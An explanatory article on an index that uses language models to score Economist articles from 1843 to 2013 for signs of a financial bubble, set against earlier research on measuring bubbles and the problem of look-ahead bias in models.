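# The London Business School and Cambridge bubble index: how AI turned Economist articles into a bubble probability

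## What a financial bubble is and why it is hard to measure

In November 2026 Marco Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, reported an index that estimates the probability that a market is in a bubble. They built it by having large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) read about 796,000 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reported that for September 2026 one version of the index gave a 97 percent probability of a bubble in AI stocks and two others gave about 40 percent.

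A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what expected earnings justify. People usually identify one only after prices have fallen back. A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. People often mention the two together, but a bubble can last for years without a crash, and prices can also crash when there was no bubble.

### Why a high price proves little

The price that expected earnings justify is called fundamental value: the worth today of all the money that investors can expect an asset to pay them in future. Suppose a company pays all its earnings to its shareholders, will earn $5 a share next year, and will increase its earnings by 3 percent a year forever. Investors want an 8 percent annual return for holding something this risky. The simplest pricing formula, the Gordon growth model, divides next year's payment by the required return minus the growth rate, which gives a fundamental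 value of $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $100 a share.

If the share trades at $250, it looks like a bubble. But if the assumed growth rate is 6 percent, the formula gives $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.06), or $250, which matches the price exactly even though the company and next year's earnings are the same.

The growth rate is a forecast that runs decades ahead, and investors disagree about it. Anyone who calls the $250 share a bubble is claiming that growth will be closer to 3 percent than to 6, which is hard to know for a new technology.

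Uncertainty about growth makes a bubble even harder to measure, because it raises the fundamental value. Suppose the company's growth is equally likely to turn out to be zero or 6 percent. The average is still 3 percent, but the share is worth $62.50 in the first case and $250 in the second. A fair price is therefore about $156, well above the $100 the share would be worth if growth were certain to be 3 percent.

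Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this reasoning to defend the prices of the dot-com years. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, and was back at 1,114 in October 2002. Other economists had argued that internet companies would have needed implausible growth to justify their peak prices. Pastor and Veronesi replied that this argument assumes that growth is known. In their example, a stock costs 50 times its next dividend and investors require a 20 percent return. If everyone knows the growth rate, it must be 18 percent to justify the price. If the growth rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an expected rate of 13.06 percent is enough.

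The example is a bit generous. Its assumed growth rates reach almost 20 percent, where the formula's price approaches infinity, so a small share of very high-growth outcomes accounts for much of the price. Pastor and Veronesi based their case instead on a fuller model built around the ratio of market value to book value, and concluded that the uncertainty needed to match the Nasdaq's peak was high but plausible. They granted that some investors had behaved irrationally, and claimed only that the prices by themselves don't prove it. So even four years after the peak, when the whole rise and fall was known, economists could still disagree about whether it had been a bubble.

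### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, dislikes the word "bubble". He developed the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all available information. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". In Fama's view, nobody has identified a bubble unless they can say in advance that the decline is coming.

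Fama pressed the point in June 2016 in a conversation with the behavioral economist Richard Thaler, which Chicago Booth Review published. Thaler defined a bubble as prices above a rational valuation of the securities. Fama answered, "That's great, but what's the test of that?" Thaler gave one clear example, a mutual fund with the ticker symbol CUBA that owned nothing in Cuba. It had long traded at 10 to 15 percent less than its holdings were worth, but when President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, its price jumped to 70 percent more than they were worth. Fama called this an anecdote. Thaler conceded that for something as large as the housing market, where nobody can check the price against a known value, people can only suspect a bubble.

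Fama was also unimpressed by people who had called past bubbles correctly. He complained in WABE's *What's A Bubble?* that after each bubble the media find somebody who predicted it, but nobody checks that person's other predictions to see whether it was luck. He said he would be convinced if Robert Shiller, the Yale economist who shared his Nobel prize and had warned of both the dot-com and housing bubbles, could predict the next ten. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. Bubbles are too rare for any one forecaster to build up a statistically useful record.

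Researchers can study many more booms by looking at industries rather than whole markets. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) searched US stock returns since 1928 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. Prices then crashed in 21 of the 40 cases, meaning that they fell by at least 40 percent from some point in the following two years.

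Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7 percent over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. But that average combines the industries that crashed, which lost 42 percent over two years, with the rest, which gained 46 percent. Health-care stocks more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, a rise that looked as much like a bubble as any in the sample, and then rose by more than 65 percent a year for another three years.

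Fama was wrong, or at least incomplete, about the odds of a crash. The base rate of a crash, meaning how often one happens regardless of warning signs, was 14 percent for a US industry in any two-year period. After a sharp price rise, the probability of a crash was much higher, and steeper rises increased it further. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on stock-market sectors outside the United States, where the base rate was 24 percent.

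| Minimum two-year rise | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Run-ups abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Run-ups that ended badly were more likely than the others to have rising volatility, many newly issued shares, accelerating prices, and the biggest gains among the youngest companies. Sales growth did not help to separate the two groups in the US data.

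The 80 percent figure is based on 15 cases, and the cases overlap. Four of the 21 crashes are industries caught up in the boom of 1929, and another four are parts of the dot-com bubble. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this overlap, and the foreign data show a similar pattern, but the sample still contains few separate bubbles. The team had hoped for "some amazing marker of a bubble", Greenwood told Guo (2026) in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, but they found a set of clues instead. Based on those clues, he described AI stocks as "early bubble" in January 2026.

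### How rare bubbles are

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) has the longest count of bubbles, covering 232 years of monthly prices for 100 large US companies. Because measuring fundamental value requires a valuation model, the paper defines a bubble by prices alone, as a large boom followed by a crash that wipes out all of the boom's gains.

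The market had risen by 50 percent or more over the previous three years in 394 of about 2,700 months. Within five years, 144 of those booms had been followed by another gain of at least 50 percent, and only 50 had fully reversed. The market had doubled in just 65 months, of which 10 were followed by a full reversal and 7 by another doubling. Doublings that fully reversed therefore account for about a third of one percent of the record. The evidence is even thinner than these counts suggest, because the three-year windows overlap and a single event such as the crash of October 1929 appears in many of them. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that the ten reversals may come from just one or two episodes, and that precise odds based on so few cases are anecdote rather than evidence. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), an earlier and broader study of stock markets around the world since 1900, similarly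 found that about 10 percent of markets that doubled gave back their gains.

Goetzmann and colleagues also reran the industry test on data from 1871 to 1938 and on data running up to 2024. Average returns after a boom were again unremarkable, and crashes were again more common than usual. But further booms were also more common, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that big gains became no more likely after a run-up and that past volatility explained only a little of the extra crash risk. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Goetzmann and colleagues looked here at industries that doubled within one year and at what happened in the year after, while Greenwood and colleagues allowed two years for each and counted a crash even if prices had first climbed much higher. The disagreement still matters to shareholders, because Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that a boom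 is a warning of falling prices, while Goetzmann and colleagues' results suggest that it is a warning of large moves in either direction.

Defining a bubble as a boom plus the crash that undoes it also means that no market can be in one today, because the crash hasn't happened yet. A probability that AI stocks are in a bubble now must therefore be the probability either that prices are above fundamental value, which nobody can observe, or that the present resembles the run-up to past episodes that historians have agreed to call bubbles.

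The rarity of bubbles also limits how reliable even a good alarm can be. Suppose that 10 months in every 100 belong to a bubble, and that an alarm goes off in 8 of those 10 but also in 18 of the 90 normal months. Only 8 of its 26 alarms are real, so the chance of a bubble when it goes off is about 31 percent. That is about three times the base rate of 10 percent, which makes the alarm useful, but each alarm is still more likely to be false than real.

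### Being in a bubble and heading for a crash

Saying that a market is currently in a bubble is different from forecasting a crash, and such a forecast is not worth much without a date. Even in the 21 industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues found had ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 percent on average after the boom first met their threshold, and took an average of six months to peak. German technology stocks met the threshold in March 1998 and kept climbing for 23 months. Shiller drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and they later doubled.

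An investor who identifies a bubble too early can lose as much money as one who is wrong about it. Landoni and Wang (2025) recall in *AI Bubble* that Julian Robertson, a hedge fund manager, recognized the technology bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before it burst.

Coverage of the new index has blurred the distinction between a bubble and its collapse from the start. London Business School's own article, co-written by one of the study's authors, put both in its headline, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026). *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) went further by dating the possible burst to the present. The 97 percent is the probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026, not the probability of a crash, and it doesn't indicate when a crash might happen.

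### Why researchers turned to text

Prices record what investors paid for shares but not why they thought the shares were worth it, and those reasons separate a bubble from a justified boom. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller defines a bubble as a situation where news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm that spreads from person to person, amplifying the stories that might justify the rise. If he is right, some of the evidence should be in print. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) argues that theories of bubbles depend on what investors believe, and that the narratives of the day offer a way to learn about those beliefs.

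Old articles also help address Fama's complaint about hindsight. Nobody surveyed investors about railway shares in the 1840s, but journalists wrote about them without knowing how the railway mania would end. Their articles record journalists' opinions at the time, which may differ from those of the people who bought the shares.

The obstacle used to be that no team of economists could read hundreds of thousands of articles and judge them all by the same standard. A large language model can at least try. In *Parsing the Pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) used such models to turn press reports into measures of sentiment about growth and inflation, which closely tracked the official statistics. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bybee (2023) used a model to generate economic expectations from historical news. These expectations closely matched survey results, including many of the same mistakes.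 Bybee then used the method to produce 120 years of expectations, including decades before such surveys existed.

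## Newspaper measures of speculation and financial crises before the index

Most surveys of what investors and forecasters expect go back only 20 to 40 years, Bybee told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. They also leave out much of what economists would like to know, as Chaudhry (2025) pointed out in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*. Researchers have turned to newspapers to fill these gaps. They first counted words, later sorted texts by subject, and now use language models to interpret them.

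Suppose a newspaper in 1845 printed this sentence: "Clerks are borrowing to buy railway shares, certain that someone will pay more for them next month." It clearly describes a bubble without using the word, and each technique handles it differently.

### Counting words in The Times

The longest measure comes from Queen's University Belfast. In *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025) searched the business section of *The Times* of London, about 1.2 million articles and 640 million words, for "bubble", "mania", and any word beginning with "speculat", "gambl" or "overtrad". Overtrading is an old word for speculation.

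An article received one point for each of the five terms it contained, however often it repeated them. Quinn and colleagues added up each month's points, divided the total by the number of words in that month's business pages, because the size of the newspaper changed over time, and multiplied the result by 10,000 to make it easier to read. If the business pages ran to 200,000 words and the articles received 40 points, the index would be 40 ÷ 200,000 × 10,000, or 2. The monthly index averaged 1.31.

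The index was low until about 1825, high until about 1890, and low again until about 1967. It then climbed to a peak in early 2007 and fell back. Quinn and colleagues link these long swings to government debt, which averaged 77 percent of GDP when speculation was heaviest and 161 percent when it was lightest. They argue that a government with large debts pushes banks and investors to lend to it, which leaves less money for speculators. Speculation also tended to rise almost three years after interest rates fell.

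The index rose sharply during the railway manias of 1836 and 1845, with smaller spikes in 1987 and during the dot-com boom and the housing boom of 2005 to 2007. But it doesn't register the canal mania of the 1790s, or the bubbles in bicycle and brewery shares a century later. Quinn and colleagues think the index, which measures speculation in the whole economy, missed the bicycle and brewery bubbles because they never spread beyond two minor industries. The index can also rise when there is no bubble. Of the several spikes before 1825, only one, in 1808, falls in a period that historians regard as a speculative boom, and the high readings of 1830 and 1831 coincide with unrest over voting reform.

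Word counts can mislead because words can have more than one meaning. A reporter may mention speculation about when a company's chairman will retire, for example. Quinn and colleagues checked the headline of every article that contained one of their terms and concluded that nearly all the uses were financial. When they built a similar index from the *Financial Times*, using commentary that wasn't limited to business, it spiked during both world wars because writers were speculating about politics and the fighting.

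The sentence about the clerks would score zero because it contains none of the five terms, while "Nobody could call railway shares a bubble" would score one point. Scores also depend on which words were in fashion. *The Times* used "overtrading" mainly in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and "bubble" became common only in the 1990s. Over the 235 years, only about one business article in 370 contains the word "bubble", so the index mostly tracks the word "speculation".

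The index predicted banking crises. It averaged 1.92 in crisis years and 1.31 in other years. It usually rose over the five years before a crisis and tended to fall in the crisis year. Quinn and colleagues don't claim this proves that speculation caused the crises.

British shares returned an average of about 22 percent over the five years following the 25 percent of months with the highest readings, compared with about 9 percent following the 25 percent with the lowest. These are log returns, which are close to ordinary percentage gains when the gains are small. An investor who sold on high readings would, on average, have missed the higher returns.

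### Sorting headlines by subject

A researcher who counts words has to decide in advance which ones matter. A topic model, a statistical method, finds groups of related words without being given a list. The most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each topic as a set of words, each with a probability, and each text as a mixture of topics. In this model, a writer produces each word by picking a topic from the text's mixture and then a word from that topic.

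This assumption lets a computer work backwards, even though nobody writes like this. The researcher supplies the texts and chooses the number of topics, and the computer searches for the topics and mixtures most likely to have produced those texts. Because "savings", "lending" and "banks" often appear together, they get high probabilities in the same topic. A person then names each topic based on its most typical words.

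Ristolainen, Roukka and Nyberg (2024), in *A thousand words tell more than just numbers*, applied the method to 171,711 article titles from 1870 to 2016 in six newspapers, including *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Times of India*. Each title names one of 17 developed countries and contains at least one economic keyword. The team first removed words specific to one time or place, so that the model would find a general topic of war rather than one about Vietnam. They settled on 110 topics, partly by judgment, and could clearly name more than 82 percent of them. The typical words of one topic are "banking", "system", "giant", "scandal", "beats", "sector" and "crises". This topic's share of headlines about the United States jumped in the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907, and again in 2008.

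Ristolainen and colleagues then tested whether changes in the topics came before financial crises. They calculated each topic's share of the headlines for every country and year and averaged the shares over three years. They used these averages to train a random forest of 5,000 decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions of whether a crisis is coming. The data contained 72 crises. For comparison, they trained another forest only on economic and financial statistics such as credit growth.

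They graded the forests by AUC, a pairwise ranking score. Each pair has one year that came shortly before a crisis and one normal year, and the model gets the pair right if it gives the pre-crisis year the higher probability. The score is the percentage of all such pairs that the model gets right, and guessing would get 50 percent.

| Crisis within | Economic data only | Economic data and topics | Topics only |
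|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62.6% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 years | 79.4% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 years | 83.8% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| 4 years | 82.7% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

Headlines helped a lot in predicting crises two or more years ahead, but didn't help one year ahead. Ristolainen and colleagues conclude that the news contains information about how crises build up but not about when they start.

The three-year horizon may also make the test easier. Each crisis provides one warning year at a one-year horizon but three in a row at a three-year horizon, and those three look very similar because the topic shares are three-year averages. Each tree is scored on observations randomly left out of its training. A tree could therefore train on the United States in 1904 and 1906, be tested on 1905, and get the right answer by matching it to the neighboring years, without having learned any general warning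 sign. Ristolainen and colleagues report that topics also improved predictions in a separate out-of-sample forecasting test, which is better evidence. But scores above 90 percent probably exaggerate how well the method would predict the next crisis.

The researchers also checked whether the topics were only an indirect measure of mood. They scored each headline for positive and negative words, allowing for phrases such as "not good", which a plain count would treat as positive. Unlike adding the topics, adding this score to the economic data did not improve the predictions, and the ranking score at two years was 79.1 percent.

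A topic model would probably assign the sentence about the clerks to topics such as railways, credit and shares, without being given a list of words to look for. If many newspapers began printing similar sentences, those topics would make up more of the coverage. But the model ignores word order, and researchers usually delete short, common words such as "not" before running it, so "Clerks are not borrowing to buy railway shares" would produce almost the same result as the claim that they are.

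### Starting from theories of bubbles

Ristolainen and colleagues derived their topics from the headlines, whereas Chen and colleagues started with theories of why bubbles form and asked what signs each would leave in the press. Chen's team collected 765,645 articles published between 1975 and 2021 in major newspapers and other publications. Each article contained the word "market" at least five times. From these they extracted about 4.7 million sentences that mentioned a particular country.

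If bubbles grow out of enthusiasm, the press should sound optimistic while one is forming. Chen and colleagues measured tone by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones, using word lists designed for finance. Another theory attributes bubbles to disagreement. Optimists can buy, but pessimists often can't easily bet against a share, so the optimists set the price. The tone should then vary widely from one sentence to the next. A third possibility is that one exciting story crowds out the others, which would concentrate coverage on a few topics.

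They also measured how close each sentence was in meaning to "There is an asset bubble", "The risk level in the market is high" and "It is a good time to invest in the market". Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In principle, the sentence about the clerks could be rated close to "There is an asset bubble" without sharing any words with it.

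Chen and colleagues then tried to predict how much a statistical measure of explosive price growth would change in the following month. In the United States, optimistic coverage and talk of opportunity tended to come before an increase, as the enthusiasm theory predicts. Contrary to the other two ideas, varied tone and concentrated coverage both tended to come before a decrease. The team suggests that coverage often becomes concentrated because something bad has happened. The effects were small. Tone, the best single predictor, explained 3.7 percent of the variation in the next month's change, though this was more than the 0.65 percent explained by the best economic variable.

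Optimistic coverage was a sign that a bubble was growing, but the pattern reversed once prices had set off a bubble signal. The market was then more likely to crash by 40 percent within two years if coverage over the previous two years had been gloomy and had said little about opportunity. This is a serious problem for any index built on tone alone, because the same reading can mean opposite things at different stages.

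### Asking a language model what the news implies

A language model can take account of word order, negation and context. Bybee gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the headlines of 300 randomly chosen *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021, and asked whether the news would increase or decrease an economic quantity, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The prompt allowed "uncertain" as an answer and required an explanation in fewer than 25 words.

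A 1989 headline reported that Japan would open its mobile phone business further to American companies. GPT-3.5 predicted that US share prices would rise because phone companies could grow, and that consumer prices would fall because of greater competition. The prediction about consumer prices could not have come from a list of positive and negative words.

Bybee combined the answers into a single number by subtracting the "decrease" answers from the "increase" answers and dividing by their sum. Over the whole period, 15.1 percent of the answers about the S&P 500 were "increase" and 26.8 percent were "decrease", which gives (15.1 − 26.8) ÷ (15.1 + 26.8), or about −0.28. The other 58 percent were "uncertain" and were not counted. The quarterly series had a correlation of 0.59 with a survey of chief financial officers. To check for look-ahead bias, in which a model uses knowledge of what happened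 later, Bybee repeated the comparison with articles that appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the series matched surveys about as well.

Covering 120 years this way would have cost too much, because OpenAI charges for every query. Bybee therefore trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, and used *The New York Times* for the years before 1984. On the S&P 500 question, the correlation between the two models' answers was 0.57 for *Journal* articles but only 0.28 for *Times* articles, so the expectations for the earlier years are less trustworthy.

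To separate reasonable expectations from excessive ones, Bybee removed whatever a forecaster could have derived from the economic statistics of the time. Bybee then took the common movement in what was left as a measure of irrational optimism or pessimism, which the paper calls sentiment.

Bybee tested this measure on the industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues had studied. Industries whose daily returns moved more closely with sentiment were more likely to crash. In the booms that crashed, sentiment also reacted more strongly to rising prices, which is the feedback Shiller describes. Simple rules based on these patterns predicted about 80 percent of the crashes. An investor who avoided the industries the rules flagged would have done better than one who held every booming industry.

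Bybee told Chicago Booth that this was the advance evidence of bubbles that Fama had asked for. It comes closer than most earlier work because the signal is available before the crash. But the test reuses a few dozen overlapping booms that researchers had already searched for warning signs, and it doesn't predict any future bubbles.

Bybee's prompt would only have GPT-3.5 predict whether the news in the invented sentence would raise or lower share prices. The answer would not show that the writer was describing a bubble, even though GPT-3.5 could probably work out what the clerks were doing. "Increase" would be sensible because eager buyers push prices up, but so would "decrease", because people who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell in a hurry.

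### Combining news with economic data

Atsiwo (2025), in *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news*, tried to predict bubbles in the S&P 500 directly. Atsiwo first used a statistical test on the ratio of share prices to dividends, which labeled 128 months since 1951 as bubbles. A small language model then scored news headlines from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Atsiwo trained several models to predict the labels from average news sentiment and six economic measures, including GDP, inflation and interest rates.

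The best model was right 98 percent of the time, but Atsiwo concluded that news sentiment brought only a marginal improvement. Sentiment ranked last of the seven predictors in all four models based on decision trees.

Both results are less clear than they look. Atsiwo converted monthly and quarterly figures into two-week steps by drawing smooth curves between the known values. Neighboring observations are therefore nearly identical, and the model can use a smooth series such as GDP almost like a calendar to identify the period. News sentiment fluctuates too much to be used this way.

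The scores of the simpler models fit this explanation. A method that copies the labels of the most similar observations was right 97 percent of the time. Logistic regression, which has to find a general relationship, was right 75 percent of the time, while always answering "no bubble" would have been right for about 79 percent of the test observations. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that economic data can predict bubbles and that news can't.

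### What was still missing

General optimism or pessimism was a poor guide in most of this research. More specific information, such as which subjects filled the headlines or which industries rose and fell with sentiment, did better. It was therefore natural to ask whether each article described a bubble, but nobody had done so for a single publication over a long period.

Quinn and colleagues had a long, consistent source but could only count words. Chen and colleagues looked for sentences about bubbles, but their articles begin in 1975 and come from many publications, so a change in their results could reflect a change in the mix of publications. Bybee used a model that could interpret text, but switched newspapers in 1984 and asked the model about the economy rather than bubbles. Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Yannelis scored bubble language in a single long-running source, *The Economist*,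 which was first published in time to cover the railway mania.

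## Scoring The Economist's articles from 1843 to 2013

*The Economist* first appeared in September 1843, two years before the railway mania peaked. Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Yannelis used 796,000 of its articles, or about 390 a month. A language model picked out the articles about financial markets and scored each one for signs of a bubble. The team then turned the scores into a monthly series.

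### Why one magazine

Because all the articles come from The Economist, a jump in the series can't come from a change of source, as it could when Bybee switched newspapers. Few publications cover the whole period from the railway mania to the housing boom, and even fewer have reported regularly on markets outside their own country. The team needed foreign coverage because the bubbles they studied took place in ten countries, according to Techkoll.

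Another advantage of a weekly magazine is that it mixes news with opinion, so its writers often say whether they think prices make sense, which a daily report of share prices may not do. Most articles in *The Economist* are also unsigned and follow a house style, so a new reporter who is excitable in tone should affect the scores less than at other publications.

The Economist has changed a great deal since it was founded. In 1845 it added *Bankers' Gazette, and Railway Monitor* to its title, and for decades it devoted many of its pages to market reports and commodity prices. By 2013 it was a magazine of world affairs with a finance section. If the researchers had measured only the share of each issue about speculation, their index could have fallen as the magazine printed more about politics, even if its writers were as worried about markets as before.

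### Finding the financial articles

The filter reduces this problem. Wilkins reports that it flagged about 468,000 articles, or 59 percent of the total, as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets". That is about 230 a month. The filter should exclude an obituary that mentions its subject once worked at the stock exchange, but keep a report on the price of railway shares.

The filter is fairly broad, letting through 59 percent of a general magazine, so it is less likely to miss an early warning in an article mainly about something else, such as a parliamentary debate on railway bills. But it probably also lets in thousands of routine market reports with no opinion on whether prices are too high.

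Scoring this many full articles would have been too expensive for Bybee, but language models have since become cheap enough to use on whole archives. If the average article is 1,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), the full archive is about 800 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, processing it once would cost about $800.

### What the model looked for

Wilkins describes the scores only in general terms, as measures that included the presence of specific financial indicators and the intensity of speculative narratives. *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports more specifically that the model identified language about excessive speculation, worries about valuation, warnings from regulators, and investor mania.

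The sentence about the clerks can be extended into a short article to show how this might work. The article is invented, and so are the company and the scores:

> Shares in the Northern Junction Railway have doubled since August, though the company has not laid a mile of track. Clerks are borrowing to buy them, certain that someone will pay more next month. To justify the price, the line would have to earn three times as much as any railway in England. The Board of Trade has cautioned the public against new schemes.

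| Reported category | Evidence in the invented article | Invented score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive speculation | Clerks borrow money to buy shares they plan to resell | 9 |
| Valuation worries | The price assumes earnings that no English railway has achieved | 8 |
| Regulatory warnings | The Board of Trade cautions the public | 6 |
| Investor mania | Buyers are certain of a profit and the price has doubled | 8 |

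Like the original sentence, the longer article would score zero on a word count. A language model could also give a low score to an article full of words such as "bubble" and "mania", such as a review of a book about the South Sea Bubble of 1720, which has no bearing on current share prices. The model will do this reliably only if its instructions are to judge the market at the time of writing.

The press coverage leaves out those instructions, which matter a great deal, as well as the scale and the full list of scores. Wilkins calls the model "specially-trained" but doesn't name it. The phrase could mean that the team fine-tuned a model by showing it many articles with the correct scores and adjusting it until its own scores were close to them. But journalists also use "trained" loosely for a model that has only received written instructions, known as a prompt.

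A fine-tuned model can pick up mistaken ideas about what a bubble looks like from whoever scored its training examples. A prompted model's scores depend on the wording of the request. It might score the invented article lower if asked whether the writer *says* that shares are overpriced than if asked whether the article *suggests* it.

The usual way to check such scores is to have two people independently score a few hundred of the same articles, drawn from every decade. If the model agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other, its scores are about as reliable as a person's. The coverage doesn't report whether the team did this. Hindsight makes the check particularly weak here, because the human readers also know about the crash of 1929, and their scores could match the model's because both are influenced by that knowledge.

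### From articles to months

A month's score combines about 230 articles, most of them unrelated to bubbles. Suppose that in October 1845, 20 articles resemble the invented one, whose four scores average 7.75, and the other 210 score 1. The month's average would be (20 × 7.75 + 210 × 1) ÷ 230, or about 1.6, compared with 1 in a month with no such articles. If the researchers instead counted the share of articles scoring above 5, the result would rise from zero to almost 9 percent.

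The choice matters most for bubbles in a single industry or a distant country. An average over every financial article could easily hide a boom that the magazine covers in two articles a month, just as the *Times* index missed the bicycle and brewery bubbles. Scoring each country's articles separately would help, but it would leave some countries with very few articles in some months. The coverage doesn't describe how the team handled this, though Wilkins reports that they fed the scores into three models that weighted them differently.

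Averaging reduces random errors in the scores. If the model's score for a single article is typically off by 2 points, and the errors are unrelated to one another, the average of 230 articles will typically be off by only 2 ÷ √230, or about 0.13 points. A model can therefore score many articles wrongly and still produce a useful monthly series. But averaging doesn't remove errors in the same direction, which a model could easily make if its training data covers what happened after the articles were published.

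### A reader who knows the ending

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. A modern model's collection includes many accounts of the Wall Street crash and the collapse of internet shares, and may include old issues of *The Economist*.

An article from September 1929 might report that brokers' loans have reached another record and that investment trusts are in strong demand. A reader at the time might have found this slightly worrying. If the input includes the date, or the name of a trust that became famous for its collapse, the model may associate the article with the crash and give it an 8 rather than a 6. The same article dated 1925 might get a 6. This association can raise the score even if the model never explicitly mentions the crash, so a written explanation of the score might not reveal the problem.

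Even a small bias of this kind can make a worthless index look useful. Suppose that monthly scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common in bubble months and normal months. The index's pairwise ranking score is then 50 percent, no better than chance, with ties counting as half. Now suppose that hindsight adds one point to every bubble month. The bubble month scores higher in 15 of the 25 possible pairs and ties in 4, so the ranking score rises to 17 out of 25, or 68 percent, even though the index is no better at identifying a bubble while it is happening.

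Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found a model doing this in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They asked it to list the risks facing companies, based on what executives had said on calls with investors in late 2019. The model sometimes mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic, which nobody on those calls could have known about.

Using a model to forecast is especially risky because its answer can come from training data about what happened. Using it to describe an article is safer because the evidence is in the text. The index seems to fall between these uses. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times* as writing that the articles imply an average probability of about 20 percent that a major market collapse will follow within six months. If the team got this figure by asking the model how likely each article made a crash seem, the question was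 close to a forecast.

The same figure is also some of the best evidence that the model's answers weren't simply based on hindsight. According to Nangle, 20 percent is around four times the real frequency of such collapses, and the implied probability is at least 12 percent in every month of the 170 years. If the model had used information about what happened next, its probabilities would have been very low in the long stretches when no crash followed. Its answers apparently reflected the worries of the journalists, who were usually wrong. There could still be a smaller bias, in which the model follows the text but raises the probability slightly when the text is recognizably from 1929 or 2000.

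The outcome of the AI boom isn't in any model's training data, so hindsight can't raise the score of an article from 2026. If hindsight raised the scores of articles from past bubbles, a current bubble would look milder by comparison. Look-ahead bias would therefore exaggerate the index's past success without necessarily exaggerating the danger today.

### Attempts to remove the hindsight

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore everything that happened after the article appeared, didn't work when Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested it in *The Memorization Problem*. Models could recall economic and financial figures from the period covered by their training data, even when instructed to respect a historical cutoff date.

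Another approach is to hide the names and dates. Glasserman and Lin (2023) removed company names from news headlines, used a GPT model to classify the news as good or bad, and tested trading strategies based on the results. They expected the strategies to do worse without the names if the model had been drawing on information about later share prices from its training data. Instead, the strategies did better, even for the period the training data covered. They concluded that the model's general associations with well-known companies had interfered with its classification of the headlines, and that this hurt the strategies more than look-ahead bias helped them.

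That result is encouraging, but a headline contains far fewer clues than an article. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models could often work out hidden names and dates from small clues. Deleting "Northern Junction" and "August" from the invented railway article would still leave the clerks, the unbuilt railway and the Board of Trade, which make it easy to place in the 1840s. Deleting those as well would remove most of the evidence that the model is supposed to score.

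Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by testing a model only on news published after its training data ended. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) did this with GPT-4 and found that portfolios based on its reading of headlines moved in the predicted direction on about 90 percent of days. That figure includes the market's first reaction, which came too early for anyone to trade on. GPT-4 could evidently interpret financial news without knowing what came next. Bybee's similar check on GPT-3.5 was also reassuring.

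This kind of test can't be conclusive for a bubble index. Daily share-price reactions give researchers thousands of results within a few years, but there may not have been one complete bubble since a model's training data ended. The articles from 1843 to 2013 all predate the training cutoff of any capable language model.

The most thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the events it has to judge. He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, training a series of models with successive cutoff dates from 1999 onward. These models predicted the next day's share returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that look-ahead bias had contributed little in that case. The result may not apply to recognizing 1929, however, because all models have been trained on accounts of the Great Crash, while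 few retain how a particular share moved on a particular day.

For the older bubbles, a model would need a much earlier training cutoff. A group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth has developed Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on historical text, with versions that stop at 1913 and 1929. These models could score articles about the boom of the 1920s without having been trained on accounts of how it ended. But they are much smaller than modern models and were trained on far less text, so they would probably be worse at following instructions and detecting irony. Avoiding hindsight about the railway mania would require another version that stops in the early 1840s, and there may not be enough surviving text from before then to train a good model.

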